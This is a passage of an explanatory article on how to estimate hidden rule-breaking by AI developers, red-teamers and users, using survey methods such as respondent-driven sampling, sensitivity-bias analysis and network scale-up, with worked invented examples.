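# Measuring Concealed Unsafe Practices and Misuse of AI: Hidden-Population Sampling and Self-Report Surveys

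## What is being measured and why ordinary counts miss it

Measuring concealed conduct in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how often the people who build, test or use AI systems break rules in ways that no public record shows. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem with drug use, crime and other hidden behaviour, and most of the available methods come from that work.

The people in question fall into three groups. Developers and laboratory staff can take safety shortcuts, meaning they skip, weaken or misreport a safety step that the law or the developer's own rules require. An engineer might record a pre-release test as passed without running it. Red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to make them fail or behave harmfully, might leave a serious finding out of the written report because the client wants to release on schedule. Users commit misuse when they break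 the law, the provider's terms or their own institution's rules, for example by having a chatbot write emails that appear to come from a bank.

### Shares, sizes and events

A question such as "how common are safety shortcuts?" can refer to three different numbers. Prevalence is the share of a group that did something in a given period. Group size is how many people belong to the group. The number of events is how many times the thing happened. Suppose 20% of the staff at a laboratory took a shortcut last year. That is 200 people if the laboratory employs 1,000, or 2,000 people if it employs 10,000. If each of them did it three times, there were 600 or 6,000 events.

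Crime statistics keep these quantities separate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical agency of the US Justice Department, uses the number of victims to calculate prevalence and the number of victimizations to calculate a victimization rate. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which summarises the agency's national survey for that year, reports that 1.45% of people aged 12 or older, or 14.5 per 1,000, had suffered at least one violent crime. The rate of violent victimizations was 23.3 per 1,000, because some people were victims more than once. Anyone who read the higher figure as a share of people would overstate the number of victims by about 60%. The agency also counts incidents separately, because one incident can have several victims. AI incidents, meaning events in which a system caused harm or came close to it, raise the same difficulty. If five engineers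 saw one dangerous failure, a staff survey can collect five truthful reports of it.

Official counts miss much of this activity because they depend on somebody coming forward. According to Tapp and Coen, the police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations in 2024. Victims who didn't report gave reasons such as fear of reprisal, reluctance to get the offender into trouble and the belief that the police would do nothing. The proportion reported also changes from year to year, which can distort trends. For rape and sexual assault, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, while the survey's estimate of these crimes went from about 481,000 to 561,000, a change small enough to be chance. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 221,000 reported assaults in 2023 and 132,000 in 2024. A count of reports would therefore have shown a 40% fall when the survey showed none. Internal complaint files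 and public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness.

### No list to sample from

Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, called a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and admitting membership could threaten the member. He noted that standard methods then produce low response rates and answers that lack candour.

A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which a researcher draws a sample. Pollsters can use lists of telephone numbers or postal addresses, but there is no master list of email addresses, as Kennedy (2018) notes in *What are nonprobability surveys?* The three AI groups are harder to sample this way. A laboratory has a staff list, but it has little reason to give the list to outsiders who want to ask about broken rules, and contractors and former employees may not be on it. Red-teamers have no common register. A provider can list its accounts,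 but one person may hold several of them under invented names.

With a complete frame, a researcher can draw a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* includes this among the conditions that a sample survey has to meet. The researcher uses these chances to decide how much weight each answer should carry. A person with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 people, and a person with a 1 in 20 chance stands for 20.

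When there is no sampling frame, the obvious alternatives work poorly. One is to call the general public at random and screen for members of the group. Salganik and Heckathorn, in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calculate that if 1% of a city belongs to the group, a sample of 500 members takes about 50,000 screening interviews. If one adult in 1,000 worked for an AI developer (an invented figure), a sample of the same size would take about 500,000. Many members would also not identify themselves to a stranger on the telephone.

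Recruiting members from places where some are already on record, such as a clinic, is far cheaper, but those members may differ from the rest. Salganik and Heckathorn cite research from San Francisco in which drug injectors outside treatment programmes were twice as likely to have HIV as those inside. Accounts that an AI provider has banned are this kind of sample, since they show the misuse the provider caught. Researchers can also select random times at places where members gather and interview whoever turns up. This gives a sound sample of the people who attend. For red-teamers, that might mean people who go to conferences, which leaves out everyone who works alone.

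Many surveys of professionals and of the public instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for rewards. Nobody knows what chance a given person had of joining the pool. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples of US adults with three panels recruited from random postal addresses, with about 5,000 interviews in each, on 28 facts known from government sources. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the address-based panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points. Dutwin (2025) likewise describes opt-in estimates as often close to the truth for the whole nation but less stable for subgroups, so they may be unreliable for a group as small as AI developers.

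Random recruitment does not guarantee accurate estimates either. In the same comparison, all three address-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the actual figure. Pew Research Center attributes the panels' error to having too many politically and civically engaged members. The researchers knew the chance of selecting each address but could not know the chance that the person living there would join and keep answering.

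### Why people do not answer candidly

Even with a perfect list to sample from, some people would answer dishonestly. Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people give answers that make them look good. The review article *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and that its extent depends on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. People who never took a shortcut have no motive to hide one, so most of the false answers come from the people the survey is trying to count, and the errors do not cancel out.

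Looking good is only part of it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, find the usual term imprecise because it leaves out people who conceal something for their own safety. In their account, a respondent distorts an answer only when four things hold together:

- the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, who may be the interviewer, an employer, the state or even the respondent's own self;
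- the respondent thinks that this party could work out the answer;
- the respondent has a view about which answer the party prefers;
- the respondent expects a cost for giving a different one.

An engineer answering a questionnaire on a company computer may well meet all four conditions. The employer could read the answer and would rather not see an admission, and the engineer could be dismissed and lose unvested company shares. A red-teamer is more likely to be bound by a confidentiality agreement, which can make it risky to describe a client's failures to anyone, even those that were not the red-teamer's fault. Users risk losing their accounts and, if the misuse was a crime, being prosecuted. Shame can affect any of them. If one of the conditions is missing, for instance because the respondent really believes nobody can trace the answer, a direct question may work well enough.

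### From being reached to admitting the act

A survey records a concealed act only if researchers reach the person who did it, and that person agrees to answer and then admits it. The textbook *Bit by Bit* divides survey errors into problems with whom researchers talk to and problems with what they learn from those people. Failing to reach people or persuade them to take part is the first kind of problem, and failing to get an admission is the second.

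In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom took a safety shortcut in the past year. A researcher sends a survey to all 1,000. It is answered by 30% of the shortcut-takers and 50% of the other staff. Half of the shortcut-takers who answer admit what they did.

| | Took a shortcut | Did not | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 60 | 400 | 460 |
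| Said "yes" | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In the survey, 30 of 460 respondents, or 6.5%, admit taking shortcuts, while the true rate is 20%. Just over half of the gap comes from who responds, because shortcut-takers make up only 60 of the 460 respondents, or 13%. False denials then halve that figure. If 40 of the 200 shortcut-takers had left the company and dropped off the staff list, the survey would show 24 of 448, or 5.4%.

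In general, let *p* be the true prevalence, *r*₁ the response rate among people who did the thing, *r*₀ the response rate among people who did not, and *a* the share of the former who admit it when they answer. If everyone is reached, and if there are no false admissions (a "yes" from someone who has not done the thing), then:

observed share = *p* *r*₁ *a* / [*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀]

The researcher sees only the left-hand side and the overall response rate, here 46%, which are not enough to work out *p*. The survey would show 6.5% if the true rate were 20% under the conditions above. If both groups responded equally, it would also show 6.5% if the true rate were 13% and half of the shortcut-takers admitted it, or if the true rate were 6.5% and everybody was honest.

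A larger survey would not help, because the error is bias, which is the gap between the truth and the average estimate across many repeated surveys. A larger sample reduces only the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the survey with fresh random samples. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of respondents. A share of 6.5% among 460 respondents has a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 4,600 respondents who behaved in the same way, the standard error would shrink to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 6.5%, which is 13.5 points too low.

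Question formats that protect the respondent usually reduce bias but increase variance. According to Blair and colleagues, direct questions give estimates that vary little from sample to sample but may be biased, while indirect formats may give less biased but more variable estimates. In the invented laboratory, an unbiased method with a standard error of 5 points would be a much better choice, even though its results would look less precise.

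Researchers can measure both who is missing from a survey and who answers falsely only where they already know the truth. *Lost on the Way* (Sciarini and Goldberg, 2015) examines such a case in Geneva, where the embarrassing act was failing to vote. The authorities drew 1,500 citizens from the voting register after the 2011 national elections and later supplied the record of who had voted, including for people who never answered the telephone. About 53% of the sample had abstained. Among those interviewed, 39% had abstained, but only 30% admitted it. The survey therefore underestimated abstention by 22.8 percentage points, of which 14.6 came from who took part and 8.2 from false answers.

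The share of error that comes from false answers varies between surveys. Sciarini and Goldberg cite an American opt-in survey in which it was about two thirds. Their own second survey, in 2012, tested the common worry that chasing reluctant people only brings more liars into the sample. With a shorter interview and more effort to make contact, the response rate rose from 26% to 49%, and the share of abstainers who falsely claimed to have voted fell from 21% to 14%. The two surveys also differed in sponsor and in offering an online questionnaire, so the comparison cannot show which change helped, but it does not support the worry.

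Refusal is a problem even for well-funded surveys on familiar subjects. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports that 53% of eligible households completed the US government's crime survey for 2025. Rule-breakers might be the first to refuse a survey about rule-breaking, particularly if the invitation names the subject, but the evidence for this is thin. *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents* describes an experiment in which researchers invited known voters and known nonvoters to a survey and told only some of them that it was about politics. The error from nonresponse was larger among those who were told, but the difference was only marginally significant. Nonresponse and misreporting both contributed to very substantial errors overall.

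Admitting a criminal conviction is more like admitting a safety shortcut than admitting a missed election is. In *Who Is Telling the Truth?*, Preisendörfer and Wolter (2014) asked people they knew had been convicted whether they had a conviction. Of 495 respondents, 63% admitted it. The rate was 67% by post and 58% face to face, so removing the interviewer seems to have helped somewhat, but a third of the postal respondents still hid the conviction.

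Correcting a survey with a borrowed admission rate can leave the estimate far too low. Dividing the invented laboratory's 6.5% by 0.63 gives 10.3%, about half the true figure. The borrowed rate is too high for this laboratory, where only half of the shortcut-takers who answer admit it, and no admission rate, however accurate, can account for those who never answered.

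## Recruiting hidden groups through the people they know

An engineer who would ignore a stranger's survey about broken rules might answer one that a trusted colleague passed on. Snowball sampling relies on this. Researchers interview a few members of the group and ask them to recruit others, who recruit others in turn, so the researchers don't need a sampling frame.

Some surveys of software developers already recruit partly in this way. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) describes a 2013 online survey about sketches and diagrams that had 394 participants. The organisers first asked colleagues and contacts to spread the word. They then posted calls in online communities, asked German companies to forward the invitation to employees and persuaded a news site for software professionals to write about the survey. Recruitment like this can produce many responses, but nobody can say what chance a given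 developer had of taking part.

The main distortion is that people with many friends are more likely to end up in the sample than isolated people, because, as Salganik and Heckathorn explain, people recruit their friends. Suppose one red-teamer knows 20 others and another knows five. If everyone invites contacts at random, the first can expect about four times as many invitations. If well-connected red-teamers also work on more projects, and so have more findings to leave out of reports, the survey will overstate how common such omissions are. Where recruitment starts also matters, because a chain that begins among the researchers' own acquaintances may stay among people like them.

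### How respondent-driven sampling works

Respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn introduced in 1997, keeps the chain of invitations but limits how many each participant can send. It also collects the information needed to correct for popularity. A typical study has these steps:

1. Researchers choose a few members of the group, usually 5 to 10, as "seeds".
2. Each seed completes the interview and receives a fixed number of coupons, usually three, to give to other members. Every coupon has its own number, which shows who recruited whom.
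3. People who receive a coupon decide for themselves whether to contact the researchers.
4. Participants receive a payment for the interview and a further payment for each person they recruit.
5. Recruits get coupons of their own. The seeds' recruits form the first wave, the people they recruit form the second, and so on until the sample is large enough.
6. Every participant says how many members of the group they know. This number is the participant's degree.

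The limit on coupons stops a very popular person from filling the sample with friends and makes the chains longer. The double payment gives participants a reason to encourage one another. In *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations*, Leonard (2025) reviewed 39 studies and found that most paid participants both for taking part, typically the equivalent of 5 to 75 US dollars, and for each recruit, typically 5 to 20. Larger payments did not clearly bring more success. Chains can also fail to grow. In one study of Polish immigrants in London, 711 of the 778 participants were seeds, so the researchers had picked almost the whole sample themselves.

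The question about degree has to match how people recruit. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2012) examined 12 health surveys of sex workers, drug users and men who have sex with men in the Dominican Republic. Interviewers asked drug users how many people they knew who had used illegal drugs in the past three months, how many of those lived or worked in the province, how many of those were at least 15, and how many of those they had seen in the past week. The last answer served as the degree. One week was a sensible window because 79% of recruits came for their interview within a week of their recruiter's. A survey of red-teamers could ask participants how many people they know who were paid to test an AI system in the past year, and how many of those they have been in touch with in the past month.

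### Weighting by degree

The usual correction is the Volz–Heckathorn estimator, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 2008. It treats recruitment as a single invitation that passes from each person to one of their contacts at random. If all acquaintance is mutual and everyone is connected through some chain of contacts, then after many steps the chance that the invitation is with a given person is proportional to that person's degree, wherever it started. Someone with 20 contacts is four times as likely to hold it as someone with five. To cancel this advantage, each participant counts for 1 divided by their degree:

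estimated prevalence = (sum of 1/degree over participants with the trait) / (sum of 1/degree over all participants)

In an invented sample of ten engineers, four have a degree of 20, and all four skipped a safety test. The other six have a degree of 5, and one skipped a test.

| Degree | Engineers | Skipped a test | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight of those who skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
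| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| All | 10 | 5 | | 1.40 | 0.40 |

Half of the sample skipped a test, but the weighted estimate is 0.40/1.40, or 28.6%. Only relative degrees matter, so the estimate would be the same if all ten engineers doubled their answers. If only the four well-connected engineers mistakenly reported 10 contacts instead of 20, the estimate would rise to 37.5%.

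An older estimator from Salganik and Heckathorn also uses the record of who recruited whom. If every tie is mutual, the number of ties from people who skipped a test to people who did not must equal the number in the other direction. Let *D*₁ and *D*₀ be the average degrees of those who skipped and those who did not. Let *C*₁ be the share of the skippers' ties that lead to non-skippers, and *C*₀ the share of the non-skippers' ties that lead to skippers. Then:

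share who skipped = *D*₀*C*₀ / (*D*₁*C*₁ + *D*₀*C*₀)

For example, if the average degrees are 10 and 5 and the crossing shares are 30% and 20%, the result is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. In practice, researchers estimate the crossing shares from the recruitment record.

Both formulas estimate the share of the group that has a trait, but not the size of the group. They also treat each participant's answer about the trait as true, so the weighting does not correct for false denials.

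### What the weights assume

Gile and Handcock set out the conditions behind the Volz–Heckathorn estimator in *Respondent-Driven Sampling: An Assessment of Current Methodology* (2010):

- some chain of acquaintance connects every member of the group to every other;
- people who share the trait do not cluster together too strongly;
- if one person knows another, the other knows them too;
- participants report their degree accurately;
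- participants choose whom to recruit at random from their contacts;
- there are enough waves for the influence of the seeds to fade;
- the sample is a small part of the group.

The formula also assumes that recruitment follows a single chain that can return to the same person, but real recruitment branches and nobody is allowed to take part twice. Gile and Handcock tested how much these differences matter by simulating networks of 1,000 people, 20% of whom had an infection, and drawing samples of 500.

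When the seeds were a fair mix, the estimates showed no appreciable bias. When the seeds were all infected or all uninfected, the estimates were biased towards the seeds' infection status. The error was larger with 20 seeds and four waves than with six seeds and six waves, because shorter chains leave participants closer to the starting points. Stronger clustering of infected people made the bias worse and, even with a fair mix of seeds, multiplied the variance of the estimate by 3.5.

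Dropping the interviews with the seeds and the first wave almost removed the bias, but dropping the second wave as well created a bias in the opposite direction. Nobody could take part twice, so when the seeds were infected, the discarded waves had already taken many infected people out of the pool.

Field data can reveal problems with seeds. Among drug users in the Dominican city of Barahona, Gile and colleagues found that the estimate of daily drug use was 8% from the first 50 respondents and 67% from the last 50. They recommend plotting the estimate as interviews come in, collecting more data if it is still changing, and plotting each seed's chain separately. In Santo Domingo, one of three large chains of men who have sex with men produced a very different estimate of drug use from the other two, which suggests that the men belonged to separate communities.

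Such divisions can make estimates of seemingly unrelated traits less reliable. Goel and Salganik (2009) give the example of a network split by race, which can affect estimates of the share of women. The plots also don't reveal every division. If all the seeds come from one community and nobody recruits across the gap, the other community is missing from the data, and estimates from the chains may agree perfectly.

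### Whom participants invite

The researcher cannot control who gets a coupon. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, making infected contacts 20% more likely to be chosen raised the estimates whatever the seeds were. The weights could not correct this, because they depend only on how many contacts each participant has.

The Dominican surveys suggest that people's choices of whom to recruit are far from random. Drug users in Santo Domingo told Gile and colleagues that about 44% of their contacts had work, and that 49% of the people they had given coupons to did. Among those who came for an interview, 86% said they were working. The proportion rose at each stage in all four cities. Some of the rise may come from respondents exaggerating their own employment, since having a job is respectable, but the surveys may also have recruited far too many people with jobs.

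Depending on the site, between 26.3% and 69.3% of attempts to recruit an eligible person did not lead to an interview. The most common reason recruiters gave for a refusal was fear of being identified as a member of the group (26.6%). Recruiters could only report what they believed about other people's motives, and fewer than half of participants returned for the follow-up interview that asked about refusals.

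Other conditions were more nearly met. Recruiters thought that about 88% of the people they gave coupons to would have done the same for them. Participants gave inconsistent answers about their own degree when interviewers asked again at a follow-up visit. The rank correlation between the two answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. Using the second answer instead of the first changed the disease estimates by a median of only one percentage point. Because many of the diseases were rare, however, the change was more than half of the original estimate in about a quarter of cases.

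### Small groups and large samples

Weighting can make an estimate worse when the sample includes most of a small group. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers in the same proportions as the earlier sample. Forty have a degree of 20, and all of them skipped a test. The other 60 have a degree of 5, and ten of them skipped one. If all 100 take part, everyone had the same chance of selection, so the raw figure of 50% is correct, but the estimator would still reduce it to 28.6%.

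Gile and Handcock found this error even when infected people had only 10% more contacts than others. When infected people had three times as many contacts and the sample covered 95% of the population, every simulated estimate was below half the true value. When both groups had the same number of contacts on average, sampling most of the population caused almost no bias.

Newer estimators account for the shrinking pool of people left to recruit. One of them, successive sampling, requires at least a rough estimate of the group's size. When Gile and colleagues applied it to the Dominican data, most results were within one percentage point of the standard estimate, so the shrinking pool usually made little difference there. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) reports that an estimator published by Fellows in 2019 also handles large samples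 better and is less sensitive to biased seeds and uneven recruitment. Such methods may suit AI laboratories better than the original weights, but they still require respondents to report their degree honestly.

### How precise the estimates are

Even if every assumption about behaviour holds, the results can vary a great deal from one sample to the next. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated recruitment through 85 real networks mapped in earlier studies. One linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug injectors or their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. The simulated participants recruited at random, never refused and reported their degrees correctly. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations on each network, each starting with ten seeds and stopping at 500 people.

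The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual estimates were often far off. The usual measure of this spread is the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 was about as precise as a random sample of 45 people in Colorado Springs or 85 in a typical school. More than half of the 91 studies in a review that Goel and Salganik cite had planned for a design effect below 1.5.

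The published margins of error were too narrow to show the problem. Intervals that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so about 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools. In later simulations, newer methods of calculating the intervals often gave acceptable coverage, and design effects were similar to those of other complex surveys. It is therefore uncertain how precise a new study will be, particularly in a network that nobody has mapped.

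A planner who assumed the less favourable figure, a design effect of 11, would need a very large sample. Suppose 200 laboratory staff take part and 20% report a shortcut. A simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. With the design effect, the standard error rises to 9.4 points, and a 95% interval would run from about 2% to 38%.

Goel and Salganik also compared the weighted estimate with the plain average of the same sample. Weighting made hardly any difference in the schools, because most traits there had little to do with degree, the number of people someone knows. It helped much more in Colorado Springs for drug dealing, sex work and unemployment, which were more closely related to degree. Researchers studying safety shortcuts would therefore want to know whether the people who take them are unusually well connected before expecting much from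 the weights.

### A comparison with a known population

In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) studied a group that was not hidden so that they could compare estimates with the truth. They already had census and health data on 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages. Starting from ten seeds and offering soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar, they recruited 927 of the men in 54 days.

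The sample resembled the population on most characteristics, but weighting did not correct the remaining differences. Depending on the formula and sample size, only 31% to 37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the true values than the unweighted estimates. Men aged 50 or over made up 29.7% of the population, 37.3% of the sample and about 39.5% after weighting. The 95% intervals contained the true value 50% to 74% of the time.

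Interviews with local people helped to explain the errors. Some older men did not regard young unmarried men as heads of household and so did not invite them. The rewards were worth more to poorer men, which probably explains why few richer men took part. Men who had refused to take part in the earlier health research also seem to have avoided this survey. None of these differences came from having more or fewer contacts, so weighting by degree could not remove them. Weights based on the population's known characteristics improved 87% of the estimates for the full sample, but researchers studying a hidden group would not know those characteristics.

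McCreesh and colleagues conclude that respondent-driven sampling is a potentially superior form of convenience sampling, and that its results should be interpreted with caution. They had only one sample, but their conditions were favourable because the men they studied had no reason to hide that they were heads of household.

An earlier test is closer to how a survey of AI workers would probably run. Wejnert and Heckathorn recruited 159 undergraduates by email from a university of about 13,000, according to Gile and Handcock. Most of the intervals contained the true figures, though the students did not seem to choose recruits at random. Goel and Salganik add that the estimates were generally within five percentage points of the truth, but most of the traits applied to fewer than 10% of students. An error of five points is large for traits that uncommon, and students have less to lose than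 an engineer who reports a broken rule.

### Sampling places instead of contacts

Time-location sampling recruits members of a hidden group at the places where they gather, instead of through their contacts. Researchers list combinations of venue, day and time, such as a particular park on Tuesdays from 2 pm to 6 pm, and select some at random. People who attend often are more likely to be selected, so researchers ask about attendance and give frequent visitors less weight. Salganik and Heckathorn point out that private venues are usually out of reach, and that studies sometimes leave out places with few visitors because they cost too much to cover.

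The procedure could be adapted to online groups. A researcher studying people who make deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people) could list public forums and chat channels, randomly select hours, and invite every account that posted during them. The users would not need to know one another. The sample would miss invitation-only groups and people who read but don't post, and people who post from several accounts would be more likely to be selected.

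### How well the method fits AI groups

No published study appears to have used respondent-driven sampling on AI developers, red-teamers, hackers or makers of deepfakes, although a thorough search of criminology and security journals might find one. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) explains the method to researchers who study programmers and advises a large number of waves, for example 20. The method has worked outside public health, in studies of jazz musicians and of workers in unregulated jobs. How it would perform in AI therefore has to be inferred from other groups.

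The group must be defined by a trait that its members can recognise in one another. Engineers usually know which of their acquaintances are engineers but may not know which of them have falsified a test. A workable study would recruit people who build or test AI systems, then use the questionnaire to ask about shortcuts they have taken. Recruiting only people who had taken shortcuts would require participants to know about, and expose, each other's conduct.

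A single laboratory may be too small for long recruitment chains. If ten seeds each recruit two people, and every recruit does the same, the sample reaches 630 after five waves and would need 1,270 people after six, more than a laboratory with 1,000 staff could supply. Giving each person one coupon would allow 20 waves with only 210 participants, but a single refusal would end a chain. If half of all invitations failed, each chain would have about one chance in a million of reaching the twentieth wave.

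Team structure makes this harder. Colleagues on a project know each other well, and they may all skip the same test because a manager told them to. Interviewing a fifth member of such a team adds little to what the first four said. This clustering increases both the variance of the estimates and the influence of the seeds.

Recruitment may also stay within one company if its staff know few people at other developers. Choosing seeds at every company would help, as would finding people who have recently changed employers. If the chains still do not mix, Gile and colleagues' advice for divided populations would be to report each chain's result separately instead of combining them into one average. A red-teamer who freelances for several developers may link chains at different companies, but freelancers who know no other red-teamers can enter the sample only as seeds.

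Coupon numbers also link each recruiter to each recruit, which helps the analysis but is dangerous if an employer or a court obtains the records. An invitation sent through a company's email or chat system could leave a copy with the employer before the survey begins. Fear can also stop recruitment quickly. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* reports that arrests interrupted the sampling twice, and that recruitment stayed low after the second interruption. Of 1,706 coupons issued, 455 came back. If a laboratory fired one participant, the effect might be similar, though engineers do not face the same danger as those men.

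Confidentiality agreements can discourage red-teamers from inviting colleagues, since an invitation may reveal that the colleague worked on a confidential test, and can discourage the colleagues from discussing the test if invited. The people with the strictest agreements may be testing the most sensitive systems. If they don't take part, a low estimate could result from their absence rather than a low true rate, and weighting by degree would not distinguish the two. Interview studies of red-teamers face the same difficulty.

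The reward for recruiting is also hard to set. The three dollars per recruit paid in the Dominican surveys would mean little to a well-paid engineer, but larger rewards attract impostors. Goel and Salganik (2009) report that people who do not use drugs commonly try to join studies of drug injectors for the payment. Asking for a company email address or a payslip would keep most impostors out of a survey of developers, but the researchers would then know who had admitted to breaking rules.

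Recruiting through contacts is least suited to ordinary users who misuse AI. Someone who writes fraudulent emails with a chatbot may not know anybody else who does, and so would never be invited, however many waves of recruitment there are. Members of organised fraud groups and online communities of deepfake makers have more contacts, but they may know each other only by account name and have little reason to trust a link from a stranger.

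### Coded identities

Researchers can reduce the danger of being named by asking for codes instead of names. In Khan, Lee and colleagues (2017), *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size*, participants give a code for themselves and for each group member they know. Each code comes from a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an identifier into a string of characters. If one participant's code for a contact matches another participant's own code, the two codes may refer to the same person.

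One such rule, which the researchers call "telefunken", turns a telephone number into a code. Starting from the last digit, it replaces each digit with a pair. The first part of the pair is 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd, and the second is 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4 and 1 if it is between 5 and 9. Numbers ending in 472 and 090 both give 001100. Many people can share a code, so a match does not prove who someone is.

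The purpose is to estimate how many people are in the group, which ordinary respondent-driven sampling leaves open. For a simple random sample with unique codes, the calculation is:

group size ≈ participants × contacts reported / matches

Suppose 200 red-teamers each report ten contacts, giving 2,000 reports, and 100 of those reports match someone else in the sample. The estimate is 200 × 2,000 / 100, or 4,000 red-teamers. This is a form of capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Recruitment by coupon over-represents well-connected people, so Khan and colleagues adjust the formula. They also leave out ties between recruiters and recruits, which would match automatically, and allow for false matches between different people who share a code.

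In simulations, samples of 250 to 750 people gave reasonable estimates for groups of 5,000 to 40,000. Other simulations recruited people through the real friendship network of 51,406 users of Brightkite, a former social networking service. The basic version consistently underestimated the total because friends tend to share friends, so participants recruited close together matched too often. Counting only matches between chains from different seeds removed this bias. The simulations assumed that people would willingly give accurate codes, but staff who fear their employer might not.

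In a small laboratory, codes that distinguish people well enough to be useful can also identify them. Three telephone digits allow 64 different codes, so in a laboratory of 200 people about three would share each one. Eight digits allow 65,536, and almost everyone would have a unique code. An employer with a staff telephone list could then compute the code for each number and match the codes to names. A more complicated hash function would not help if the employer could run it too. The codes also don't protect people from whoever invited them, since that person knows whom they invited and may be able to guess from a published result what a colleague admitted.

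## Estimates from what people know about others

Someone who will not admit to breaking a rule may still say that an acquaintance has broken it. The network scale-up method uses such reports to estimate the size of a hidden group. Researchers ask a random sample of the general population how many members of the group they know, so the researchers don't need to find any members or persuade anyone to confess. Josephs, Feehan and Crawford (2021), in *A sample size heuristic for network scale-up studies*, trace the method to an attempt to estimate how many people died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of heroin users, sex workers, trafficked people and children's choking incidents.

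### The basic calculation

If respondents' acquaintances are a fair cross-section of the population, the hidden group should make up the same share of both. This gives the basic formula:

group size = population × (members known to respondents / all acquaintances of respondents)

Suppose a survey in a country of 10 million adults asks 1,000 respondents how many users of a banned AI tool they know. Each respondent has 300 acquaintances, which makes 300,000 ties in total, and together they report 600 ties to users. That is 0.2% of all ties, which implies that 0.2% of adults, or 20,000 people, use the tool. Two respondents may count the same user, but this does not distort the estimate, because the 300,000 ties also count people more than once.

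The calculation assumes that respondents know which of their acquaintances use the tool. Visibility is the share of a hidden-group member's acquaintances who know that the person belongs to the group. If visibility is one in five, the respondents have 3,000 ties to users instead of the 600 they reported. The estimate then rises from 0.2% to 1%, or 100,000 people, and the 1,000 answers can't show which estimate is right.

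What the method does offer is a small random error, because each respondent reports on hundreds of people. For a large population, Josephs and colleagues give this rule:

respondents needed ≈ *z*² / (*e*² × *q* × *d*)

Here *q* is the prevalence, *d* is the average number of acquaintances, *e* is the acceptable error as a share of the true figure, and *z* is about 2 for 95% confidence. Estimating a prevalence of 0.2% to within 10% of its true value takes about 670 respondents who have 300 acquaintances on average. A direct survey would need about 200,000, even if everyone answered honestly. The rule assumes that people form ties at random. When Josephs and colleagues simulated networks with a few extremely popular people, or with separate communities, the average error for rare groups was larger than planned.

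### Counting acquaintances

Few people can say how many people they know. Researchers can estimate the number by asking respondents how many people they know in groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers. If those groups make up 2% of the population and a respondent knows six people in them, the respondent probably has about 6/0.02, or 300, acquaintances. Researchers can also ask separately about relatives, neighbours, colleagues and so on, and add up the answers.

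In seven published studies that Josephs and colleagues re-examined, the average number of acquaintances per respondent ranged from 137 in Taiyuan, China, to 604 in Nebraska. Some of this difference may be real, but it also depends on how researchers define "know" and which groups they ask about. The 600 reports in the invented survey would imply a prevalence of 0.44% if respondents averaged 137 acquaintances and 0.10% if they averaged 604.

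Memory causes errors too. Research that Josephs and colleagues cite found that people undercount their acquaintances in large groups and overcount them in small ones. If the groups of known size are large and the hidden group is small, both mistakes raise the estimate.

### Reports made and reports received

Feehan and Salganik (2016), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, start from a simple piece of accounting. Whenever a respondent counts somebody as a member of the group, that person receives one report. If no one counts a non-member by mistake, all the reports go to members, and:

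group size = total reports about the group / average number of reports each member receives

The correct denominator is the number of people who would report a typical member of the hidden population, whatever the network looks like. The basic method instead uses the average person's number of acquaintances, which is correct only if the two numbers are equal.

In the invented country, respondents report an average of 0.6 users each, so a survey of all 10 million adults would collect 6 million reports. The estimated number of users then depends on the average number of reports about each user.

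| Acquaintances of a typical user | Share who would report the user | Reports per user | Estimated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | all | 300 | 20,000 |
| 300 | one in five | 60 | 100,000 |
| 200 | one in five | 40 | 150,000 |

Feehan and Salganik divide the difference between the basic estimate and the correct one into three factors:

correct size = basic estimate / (frame ratio × degree ratio × true positive rate)

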